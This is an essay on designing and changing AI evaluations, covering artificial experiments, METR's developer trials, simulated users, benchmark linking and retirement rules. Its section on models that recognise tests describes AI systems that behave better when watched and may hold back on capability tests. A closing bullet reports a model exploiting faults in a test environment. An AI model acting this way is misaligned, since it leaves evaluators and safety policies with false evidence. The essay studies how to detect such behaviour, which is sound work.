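Artificial experiments can also explain results outside the laboratory. Alan Baddeley and his colleagues found that people can repeat back fewer words when the words take longer to say. Welsh digits take longer to say than English ones, so other researchers predicted that Welsh children would do worse than English children on the parts of intelligence tests that involve remembering digits, but no worse on the other parts. Banaji and Crowder report that field studies confirmed this, though someone who had seen only the scores might have blamed the children's schools.

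### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

The psychologist Douglas Mook had already defended such experiments in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the experiment. Mook argued that researchers often don't intend to generalise their results directly to everyday life. They may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can happen, even if it rarely does.

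He used the example of Harry Harlow's experiments with baby monkeys. One theory held that infants love their mothers because their mothers feed them. Harlow gave the monkeys two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. The monkeys preferred the cloth mother even when only the wire one provided milk, so the theory was wrong. Harlow needed an artificial setting because a real mother is both soft and a source of milk, so a monkey that clings to her does not show which of the two matters. He made no claim about what wild monkeys would do if given this choice.

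The same reasoning applies to some AI evaluations. OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 showed that the official harness had held the model back, and the games did not have to resemble office work to show this. Batterman defends minimal models in physics for a similar reason, since he thinks added detail can hide a cause.

Mook's argument does not help a company that wants to know how often an agent will satisfy its customers, because the company does want to generalise. It needs to run a field study and see whether the laboratory result holds there, which Mitchell (2012) lists as another of the usual responses to doubts about artificial experiments.

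### Replies to Banaji and Crowder

*American Psychologist* devoted its January 1991 issue to the dispute. One of the replies, *On the demise of everyday memory*, objects to the comparison with chemistry because people, unlike inert chemicals, adapt to their surroundings and also choose and change them. For instance, someone with a poor memory may never miss an appointment because they write everything in a diary. A laboratory test that bans diaries would measure their memory correctly but predict poorly whether they will turn up.

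Koriat and Goldsmith point out that the two sides were arguing about three separate things: what to study, how to study it and where. Psychologists can study an everyday subject such as eyewitness memory in a laboratory, and they can sometimes run controlled experiments in natural settings.

Koriat and Goldsmith also found a disagreement about scoring. Experiments with word lists usually count the items people recall correctly and ignore the false ones. By that measure, a witness who gives 12 true details and six false ones scores higher than one who gives nine true details and no false ones, but a court would probably prefer the second witness. A psychologist could fix this by changing the scoring, without leaving the laboratory. Similarly, an evaluator who hears that an AI test is unrealistic should find out whether the complaint is about the tasks, the setting or the grader, because a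 new grader may be enough.

Banaji and Crowder's most useful argument for evaluators is that complexity is a reason for more experimental control. But they also wanted researchers to test laboratory findings elsewhere. In one of their examples, a laboratory study had found that people soon forget the exact wording of a text but remember its gist. Another researcher then gave people what seemed to be the instructions for an experiment and unexpectedly tested them on a sentence from those instructions. The effect was even clearer than in the laboratory, and the result was easy to interpret because the first study had already isolated the effect.

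### METR's trials with software developers

METR (2026) had to abandon a realistic design after developers' habits changed. Its first trial, from February to June 2025, measured how AI tools affected the speed of experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers described each task before starting it, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

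METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by 18% among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% among the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). In February 2026 METR concluded that these figures were unreliable and probably understated the benefit of AI.

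More developers refused to take part in METR's second trial because they did not want to do half their work without AI. These developers tend to expect the most from AI, so leaving them out probably lowers the estimate of how much it helps. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, because pay changed while the tools were improving.

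In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who took part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that, and eight others that each take nine hours with AI and ten without. AI would cut the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer submits only the other eight tasks, the measured saving is 10%. METR thinks the bias is limited because it seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, but in this example two of the ten tasks account for 36 of the 44 hours saved.

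Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is, which would again understate AI's benefit.

Using several agents at once could bias the result in either direction. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand. With AI, the developer spends ten minutes giving instructions and checking the output, and works on something else for the 40 minutes the agent runs. The task will seem to take 67% longer with AI if the developer records all 50 minutes, and 67% less time if they record only their ten minutes of attention. METR reports that developers found it hard to say how much time they had spent, but it does not say which way they usually erred.

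Two other problems also affect the result in an unclear direction. Some developers produced work of different quality with AI, such as more or less documentation, which a measure of time does not capture. Some also chose different kinds of task to suit the tools, and saving a lot of time on a task that nobody would otherwise have done may be worth very little.

An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), examined how much the selection might matter. Using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, it arrived at a 20% speedup, compared with METR's overall estimate of about 6%. Its author warns that 20% is not a best guess, but the result shows that reasonable people could read the same data very differently.

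METR plans to explore six other approaches, each of which avoids some of these problems but has its own weaknesses:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More developers would follow the rules | A short trial may miss effects on long projects |
| Fixed tasks that METR chooses | Developers can't hold tasks back | The tasks may not resemble the developers' usual work |
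| Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing | Developers have less reason to hold back particular tasks | More developers may refuse, and the estimate is less precise |
| Records of how developers use AI | Nobody has to work without AI | There is no random comparison group |
| Questionnaires and studies of how people spend their time | They can include people who would refuse a trial | People's estimates of their own speedup can be unreliable |
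| Tests of agents working alone | They need no developers to give up AI | They do not measure the time a person saves |

The first trial was unusual because developers chose their own tasks, but this freedom later let them hold tasks back. A trial with fixed tasks would therefore be less realistic but easier to interpret. It would complement records of ordinary use, which show what developers choose to do with AI but not how long the work would have taken without it.

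### Simulated users who make mistakes

Using a second model to play the customer makes a customer-service test more like a real conversation, but the score then depends on both models. Suppose the instructions tell the simulated customer to return a lamp and keep a kettle, but it asks to return both. The agent processes both returns, so the final order does not match the answer key, and the evaluator records a failure by the agent.

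*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The researchers kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and attributed 40.0% of the failures to the customer and 48.9% to the agent. In 45 failed conversations with real people, they attributed 62.2% to the person and 24.5% to the agent.

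An agent with 70 successes and 30 failures might therefore have caused only 18 of the failures itself. Leaving out the other 12 conversations would raise its score from 70% to about 80%. But evaluators should also check the successes, because a simulated customer who volunteers too much information can make an agent look better than it is. Evaluators can't always attribute a failure to one side, since a confusing question from the agent may cause the customer's mistake.

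A company that wants to forecast its quality of service should count failures that customers cause, because real customers will make mistakes too, but the simulated mistakes need to resemble the real ones. Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with human participants on 18 tasks, sorted by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five. Some of the gap on the tasks it had always failed is probably luck, because an agent with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Luck is a poor explanation for the drop on the other tasks, because it should have raised the success rate from 60% towards the agent's average of about 68% on all the retail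 tasks.

Estimates of how often simulated users make mistakes vary. *AURA* (2025) found that GPT-4o departed from its instructions in 11 of 50 conversations about airline bookings, though this did not always make the agent fail. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports only four incorrect replies out of 312, or 1.3%. These figures are closer than they look because the first counts conversations and the second counts replies. In conversations with ten user replies, an error rate of 1.3% per reply would affect about 12% of conversations. The choice of user model still mattered on *AppWorld-UL*, where the same agent's task-completion score was 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5.

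Existing checks on simulated users also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping too early and approving broken work. Three existing sets of quality measures each detected only five or six of them. None detected a simulated user that favoured one agent, even though the bias changed the agents' ranking. The researchers then designed their own measures, which detected all ten. Because they had already seen what the other measures missed, a fairer test would use faults chosen by someone else.

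Real people are the obvious alternative to simulated users, but they are expensive. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people replaced the simulated user on 165 tasks. On an index of how closely users behaved like real people, the best of 31 simulated users scored 76.0 and humans scored 92.7. The study also found that the benchmark's pass-or-fail score had little relation to how people rated the agent, which is a fault in the grader that a better simulated user would not fix.

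### Websites that change or contain the answers

Live websites have a similar problem because their owners can change them at any time. An agent that correctly names the cheapest flight on Monday may be wrong if it gives the same answer on Thursday. A site may also move a button or block automated visitors, and the agent's score will fall even though the agent hasn't changed.

The best protection, as with a new harness, is to rerun an older system whenever a new one takes the test. For example, an older system might score 60% in March and 52% on the same tasks in June, when a new system scores 58%. The new system is six points better on the same websites in the same month, but it would look slightly worse if its score were compared with the older system's March result.

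Web access can also raise scores, because an agent may find the answer online, as one did in METR's study of 18 software tasks. An evaluator can avoid both problems by giving the agent only saved copies of the pages. But the test then no longer measures how the agent handles changes and interruptions, which would matter to a company that wants it to work on live sites. Testing on live systems also puts other people at risk. In 2026, tests connected to real systems led to unauthorised access to outside organisations.

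### Models that recognise a test

The most serious argument for realism is that a model may recognise an artificial test and act differently in it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI systems can typically tell when someone is testing them, and they behave better when they can. The 1991 reply to Banaji and Crowder applies here too, since a chemical in a test tube does not react to being tested, as a model may.

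Tests of behaviour can mislead if the model notices it is being tested. If an agency tests whether a model would leak confidential files, and the model behaves well only when it notices a test, good results are weak evidence of what it would do in a company. METR is therefore considering highly realistic simulations, but doubts whether they will be feasible. It is also exploring ways to detect from a model's internal activity or written reasoning when it is thinking about being tested, and ways for companies to track worrying behaviour in real use.

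Whether a model recognises a test matters less when the test measures capability. A model that recognises a coding test and fixes the bug has still shown that it can fix it, unless it remembered the answer or exploited the grader. This is Mook's point about showing what can happen. A failure is harder to interpret because, as METR warns, capable models may also hold back on capability tests. This problem is worst for an agency that wants to rule out a dangerous capability, because it relies on failures as evidence. A ranking is also unreliable if one model holds back more than another.

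Making a test more realistic may not stop a model from holding back, because the model may still recognise it as a test. The evaluator can give the model the same tasks in two versions, one that is obviously a test and one that looks like ordinary work. If the two versions are equally difficult, a higher score on the second would suggest that the model holds back when it recognises a test. Equal scores are weaker evidence that it does not, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Evaluators should also look for deliberate underperformance in the transcripts, as METR does with automated monitors.

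### Adding one realistic feature at a time

An evaluator who wants both realism and an explanation can start with a simple test and make it more realistic in stages:

1. Run the simple version twice on the same systems, to learn how many outcomes change by chance.
2. Choose the missing feature that is most likely to affect the decision, and write down whether it should raise or lower the score.
3. Add only that feature, and run the old and new versions on the same tasks in the same week.
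4. Read the transcripts of the tasks where the outcome changed, including those where the system did better.
5. Correct any faults in the new feature and run it again. Add another feature only after explaining most of the change.
6. Stop when the score changes and nobody can find out why. Go back to the last version that made sense, and keep the simple version as a control for future systems.

Suppose an agent completes 160 of 200 shopping tasks (80%) when it gets full written instructions. In a second run, eight tasks change from pass to fail and eight from fail to pass, so the total is the same. The evaluator then adds a simulated customer. Now 36 tasks change from pass to fail and eight from fail to pass, and the score drops to 66%. The transcripts show that the customer often gave the wrong order number. After the evaluator corrects this, the score is 73%, and most of the remaining extra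 failures occur because the agent doesn't ask for missing details. Those failures reflect the agent's own behavior, so the evaluator can keep the simulated customer.

Suppose an evaluator replaces the saved web pages in a shopping test with live sites. The agent scores 61% on Monday and 51% on Thursday, and the transcripts do not show what changed. The evaluator should go back to the saved pages. Adding delivery delays or angry customers would make the test look more like real shopping but make the scores even harder to explain.

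Some features matter only in combination, as with the harness that both discarded an agent's notes and stopped it too early. An evaluator who has reason to expect this should test each feature alone and then both together. Testing every combination takes four versions for two features but 32 for five, so it is practical only for a few features.

The rule about stopping applies to evaluators who need to know the cause of a result. A company that only has to decide whether to buy a finished product can test it in full working conditions, with real customers and live websites, and act on the overall success rate. If the product does badly, the company will know not to buy it but may not know what the developer should fix.

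## Changing evaluations without losing comparability

Running the old and new versions of a test on the same systems shows how one added feature affects the score. When evaluators permanently change a test, they need the same comparison to relate new scores to published ones, a process testing specialists call linking.

### Shared systems and shared tasks

Linking requires some overlap between the two tests. The most direct way to get it is to run several systems on both. If five systems that scored between 40% and 70% on the old test all score about 20 points lower on the new one, a new score of 35% corresponds to roughly 55% on the old test. If the drops range from 5 to 35 points, the evaluator can't convert one score into the other.

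The evaluator can also keep some of the old tasks in the new test, which helps when a developer has withdrawn an older system and it can't be run again. Suppose that system solved 24 of the 40 tasks that both versions contain, and a new system solves 30 of them. The evaluator can compare 60% with 75% using the older system's saved results. Both systems must have the same harness and budget, and the shared tasks must not have leaked into training data in the meantime, which is a real risk because they are the oldest tasks in the new test.

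### The item-response formula

Subtracting a fixed number of points works only over a narrow range, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses an S-shaped curve instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a version of it to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

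*C* is the system's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a system scores 27% if its ability is one unit below the difficulty, 73% if it is one unit above, 88% if two above, and 95% if three above.

In the following example, systems Q and R took both benchmarks, P took only the old one, and S took only the new one. Setting the old benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 defines the scale.

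| System | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Ability, linking through Q alone | Ability, linking through Q and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | – | −1 | −1 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 | 2 |
| R | 95% | 73% | – | 3 |
| S | – | 95% | 6 | 4 |

Q's old score gives it an ability of 2. It scores 27% on the new benchmark, so *α*(2 − *D*) = −1. If the evaluator assumes that the new benchmark's slope is also 1, its difficulty is 3. S scores 95%, which puts its ability three units above that difficulty, at 6. P and S are now on the same scale, even though they were never run on the same benchmark.

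However, one shared system isn't enough to check whether the slope is 1. R, a second shared system, has an ability of 3, so with a slope of 1 it should have scored 50% on the new benchmark, but it scored 73%. Solving the equations for Q and R, *α*(2 − *D*) = −1 and *α*(3 − *D*) = 1, gives a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2.5. S's ability is then 4 instead of 6, which halves its lead over Q.

The systems run on both tests should also score well away from 0% and 100% on each. On a 100-task benchmark with a slope of 1, one extra failure lowers a system's estimated ability by 0.04 units if it was at 50%, but by about 0.42 units if it was at 98%. Evaluators who wait until every available system is close to 100% will link the two tests poorly.

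### How Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this formula on a large scale. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since those add little overlap. That left 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They then fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores at once, with a small penalty on extreme values.

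Many sets of numbers would fit equally well, because the fit stays the same if you add the same amount to every ability and difficulty, or if you stretch the scale and flatten the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index uses larger numbers. GPT-5 went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch rescaled the index, according to *General capability* (Lewis, 2026).

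The most important assumption is that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly true. On SWE-bench Verified, several Claude models score higher than the formula predicts. On GeoBench, which uses images, they score lower than predicted, while Gemini models score higher than predicted. But the assumption works fairly well overall, since the formula explains on average 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

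The index also inherits faults from its benchmarks. If broken tasks hold down a system's score, the index will underestimate its ability. Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new answers. New benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet.

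### Ranks, distances and acceleration

Lewis argues that the index can rank models but can't really measure how far apart they are. The distances come from the assumed curve, which makes a rise from 50% to 73% equal to a rise from 88% to 95% on any benchmark. Other curves can fit the scores just as well and would give different distances. He accepts that this has little effect on the overall shape of the graph. His bigger worry is that people design benchmarks to separate current models. If new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of ability, a slowdown could look like steady progress, and only the assumed curve would distinguish the two.

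The choice of scale can also change how progress looks on a graph. Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizon rises exponentially with their ability score, doubling about every 0.19 units, so progress that forms a straight line on a graph of the score forms a steep curve on a graph of the time horizon. An error of 0.2 units in a model's score would roughly double or halve its predicted horizon, which is a good reason to be cautious about horizons calculated from the score rather than measured.

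Claims about acceleration need the most care. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. But their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data where progress never sped up. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate.

### METR's change of suite

When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. By the definitions used so far this was a refinement, because the task format, the unit of scoring and the scale in minutes stayed the same. But the horizons did not all move together:

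| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131 without any change in the models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and accepts this change in what the suite measures because it considers the new suite better. The estimates changed little compared with the margins of error for single models, but extending the trend for several years would give very different forecasts with the two doubling times.

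METR changed its testing software at the same time, which could have confused the comparison, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software, and three of those models on the new tasks with both. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. On the new tasks, it was 116 with the old software and 119 with the new. The new tasks raised o3's horizon with either software, while the software had no consistent effect. METR needed this control to attribute most of the change to the tasks and to luck.

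METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, because some of the others were no longer available and the rest were too weak at release to affect the trend. It ran two models on the new tasks with the old software just before their developer withdrew them.

### METR's correction of March 2026

METR's second change, in March, affected only the statistics. METR explains that its program had mistakenly penalised steep curves when fitting each model's success rate against task length, which made all the curves slightly too flat. A strong model's flatter curve fell to 50% success at a longer task length, so its horizon was too long, while weak models' 50% horizons tended to be too short.

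The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from the roughly 14.5 hours reported by Aigazine, a news site, to 11 hours 59 minutes. This too was a refinement, and it was easy because METR could recalculate the horizons from saved results. Only figures that people copied before March can't be compared with the corrected ones. METR logs such changes by date on its results page, where readers can also choose between the old and new suites.

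### FrontierMath's second version

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch regraded the saved answers. The other was in the problem's wording, which made the saved answers useless, so Epoch reran that problem on every model that had scored above 10%. Skipping the weaker models saved effort and had little effect on accuracy, since each could have gained at most one problem in 48, or about two percentage points.

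In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review then found more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the 12 June version, which addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, two of them public.

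The new version is a refinement because a system still submits an answer that a program checks. According to Backlist, which collects posts about technology, scores went up and the rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch added new scores for selected notable models and kept the first version online under the label "v1, old". Models that weren't selected have only an old score, which readers can't compare with the new ones.

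The repaired Tier 4 soon became too easy to rank the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published less than three months later, reports a score of 98%, which would mean solving all but one of the 41 private problems. The repair was still useful, because nobody could have trusted a near-perfect score while so many of the problems had errors.

### A trend line drawn across a change of scale

On METR's old suite, GPT-5 scored 138 minutes and its successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 173, a rise of 25%. In January 2026, GPT-5 also had a score of 214 minutes on the new suite, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had only its old score. A reader who compared the newest figure for each model would have seen a decline of 19%.

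METR's own trend line combines values from the old and new suites. METR had no new figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used their old values, coloured those points differently and explained why. This is a reasonable way to show a long trend, but the early part of the line is less certain than it looks. If these models had also scored lower on the new suite, as both versions of GPT-4 did, growth since 2019 would be faster than the line shows.

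The same mistake is possible with FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the old version's 48 private problems, or 13%, and the January regrading added a seventh. Treating this score and Astra's 98% on the new version as one series would credit the models with any gain that came from the corrections. Saved results put an upper limit on that gain. Even if GPT-5 Pro had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored at most 19 of the new version's 41, or 46%. More than half of the rise therefore comes from better systems, apart from luck in individual runs and differences in how the testers ran the models. To measure the rest, an evaluator would have to run GPT-5 Pro on the new version.

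### What to rerun and what to publish

How much an evaluator has to redo depends on what changed:

| What changed | What to do with old results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key, grading program or statistical method | Recalculate them from saved answers | METR's correction of March 2026 |
| The wording of a few tasks | Rerun those tasks on the systems that people still compare | The reworded FrontierMath problem |
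| Many of the tasks | Rerun a range of systems on the whole new version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| The harness or testing software | Run the same tasks both ways | METR's comparison of its old and new software |
| The task format or unit of scoring | Start a new series, and run several systems on both tests | AISI's cyber ranges |

Estimating a slope and a difficulty takes at least two shared systems, but any two will fit the formula perfectly, so the evaluator can't use them to detect a bad link. Five or six is a sensible number when each run is affordable. With that many, the evaluator can leave out each system in turn and check whether the others predict its new score. The shared systems should come from several developers. If they were all Claude models, a new coding test would probably look easier than it is for other companies' models, which would then seem weaker than they are.

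As soon as the new version appears, the evaluator should publish both scores for systems tested on both versions, and keep doing so while anyone still relies on the old one, much as testers report results from both harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. Once the old test no longer distinguishes between systems, the evaluator only needs to keep its results online with a clear label.

A control helps distinguish a change in the test from a change in the systems. The simplest control is to run one older system on every version of the test. Another is to keep a group of tasks unpublished. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, and Epoch held back the other 20. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 and three of the 28. If OpenAI had trained it on the 28, one would expect it to have done better on those.

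METR ran a similar check that excluded its public tasks. Most time horizons changed by about 10% or less, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced almost all of this drop to a few public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them. METR suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. A control can therefore reveal a possible problem without showing its cause, particularly when it contains few tasks.

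### A safety threshold tied to a retired test

Suppose a company's safety policy requires extra security for any model that scores 88% or more on the worked example's old benchmark. The company switches to the new benchmark but keeps the 88% threshold. System Q, which had just reached the threshold on the old benchmark, scores 27% on the new one, and System R scores 73%, so the policy no longer requires extra security for either. It would now apply only to systems with an ability of at least 3.5, equivalent to 97% on the old benchmark.

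The correct new threshold is 27% whether the new slope is 1 or 2, because Q took both tests and is exactly at the threshold. A company that has to move a threshold should therefore run at least one system close to it on both tests. If it can't, it should choose the lower end of the plausible range, because missing a dangerous model is the worse error. A policy that names a test nobody runs any more is worse still, because no model can reach its threshold.

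This example is hypothetical, but a recent dispute about Anthropic's policy shows how much a threshold can depend on the measure used. Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, which concerns the pace of AI research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found a speedup of 1.9 times on the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier figure was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR also warned that the index might exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

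If a policy set its threshold at exactly twice the earlier pace, these figures would not show whether a company had crossed it, and a change in the benchmarks behind the index could move the estimate across the threshold. METR could also interview staff and examine data on training, so it did not have to rely on the index alone. Defining a threshold by a capability or an effect, with test scores as evidence for it, has the advantage of allowing other evidence to count too, but outsiders have to trust whoever weighs that evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

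### Conditions for retirement

Evaluators usually decide to retire a test after its results have begun to mislead people. METR warned in January 2026 that its new suite had few tasks the latest models could not do, and in February it called the suite nearly saturated (METR, 2026). But according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours only in May, after a model had reached that range. This was the right response, but if METR had announced the limit before that result, forecasters would have known in advance which figures to ignore.

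Written conditions also protect evaluators from the suspicion that they dropped a test because they disliked the result. OpenAI faced this suspicion when it judged SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark on which its own models had done relatively badly. The conditions below might suit a 200-task coding benchmark used to rank systems. The numbers are suggestions, and another purpose would need different ones.

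- **Start building a successor** when the best system fails fewer than 40 tasks.
- **Stop ranking the leading systems** when the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues has stayed above 0.7 for two successive major releases.
- **Give no precise estimate** for any level of difficulty at which fewer than 20 tasks remain.
- **Suspend the ranking for repairs** when experts find more than four faulty tasks in a random sample of 40.
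- **Withdraw the public tasks** when systems do better on them than on equally hard private ones by more than the margin of error.
- **Publish a range instead of one score** when the result depends mainly on how the evaluator treats cheating. METR (2026) met this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness.
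- **Run the link** while at least five systems that score between 20% and 80% on the old test are still available.

The conditions should also state who decides whether one has been met, and list the policies and published trends that depend on the test, so that their owners hear about the change beforehand. The last condition in the list is the most urgent, because an evaluator can't run a new test on a model after its developer has withdrawn it. Correcting an answer key can wait years if the model's answers are on file.
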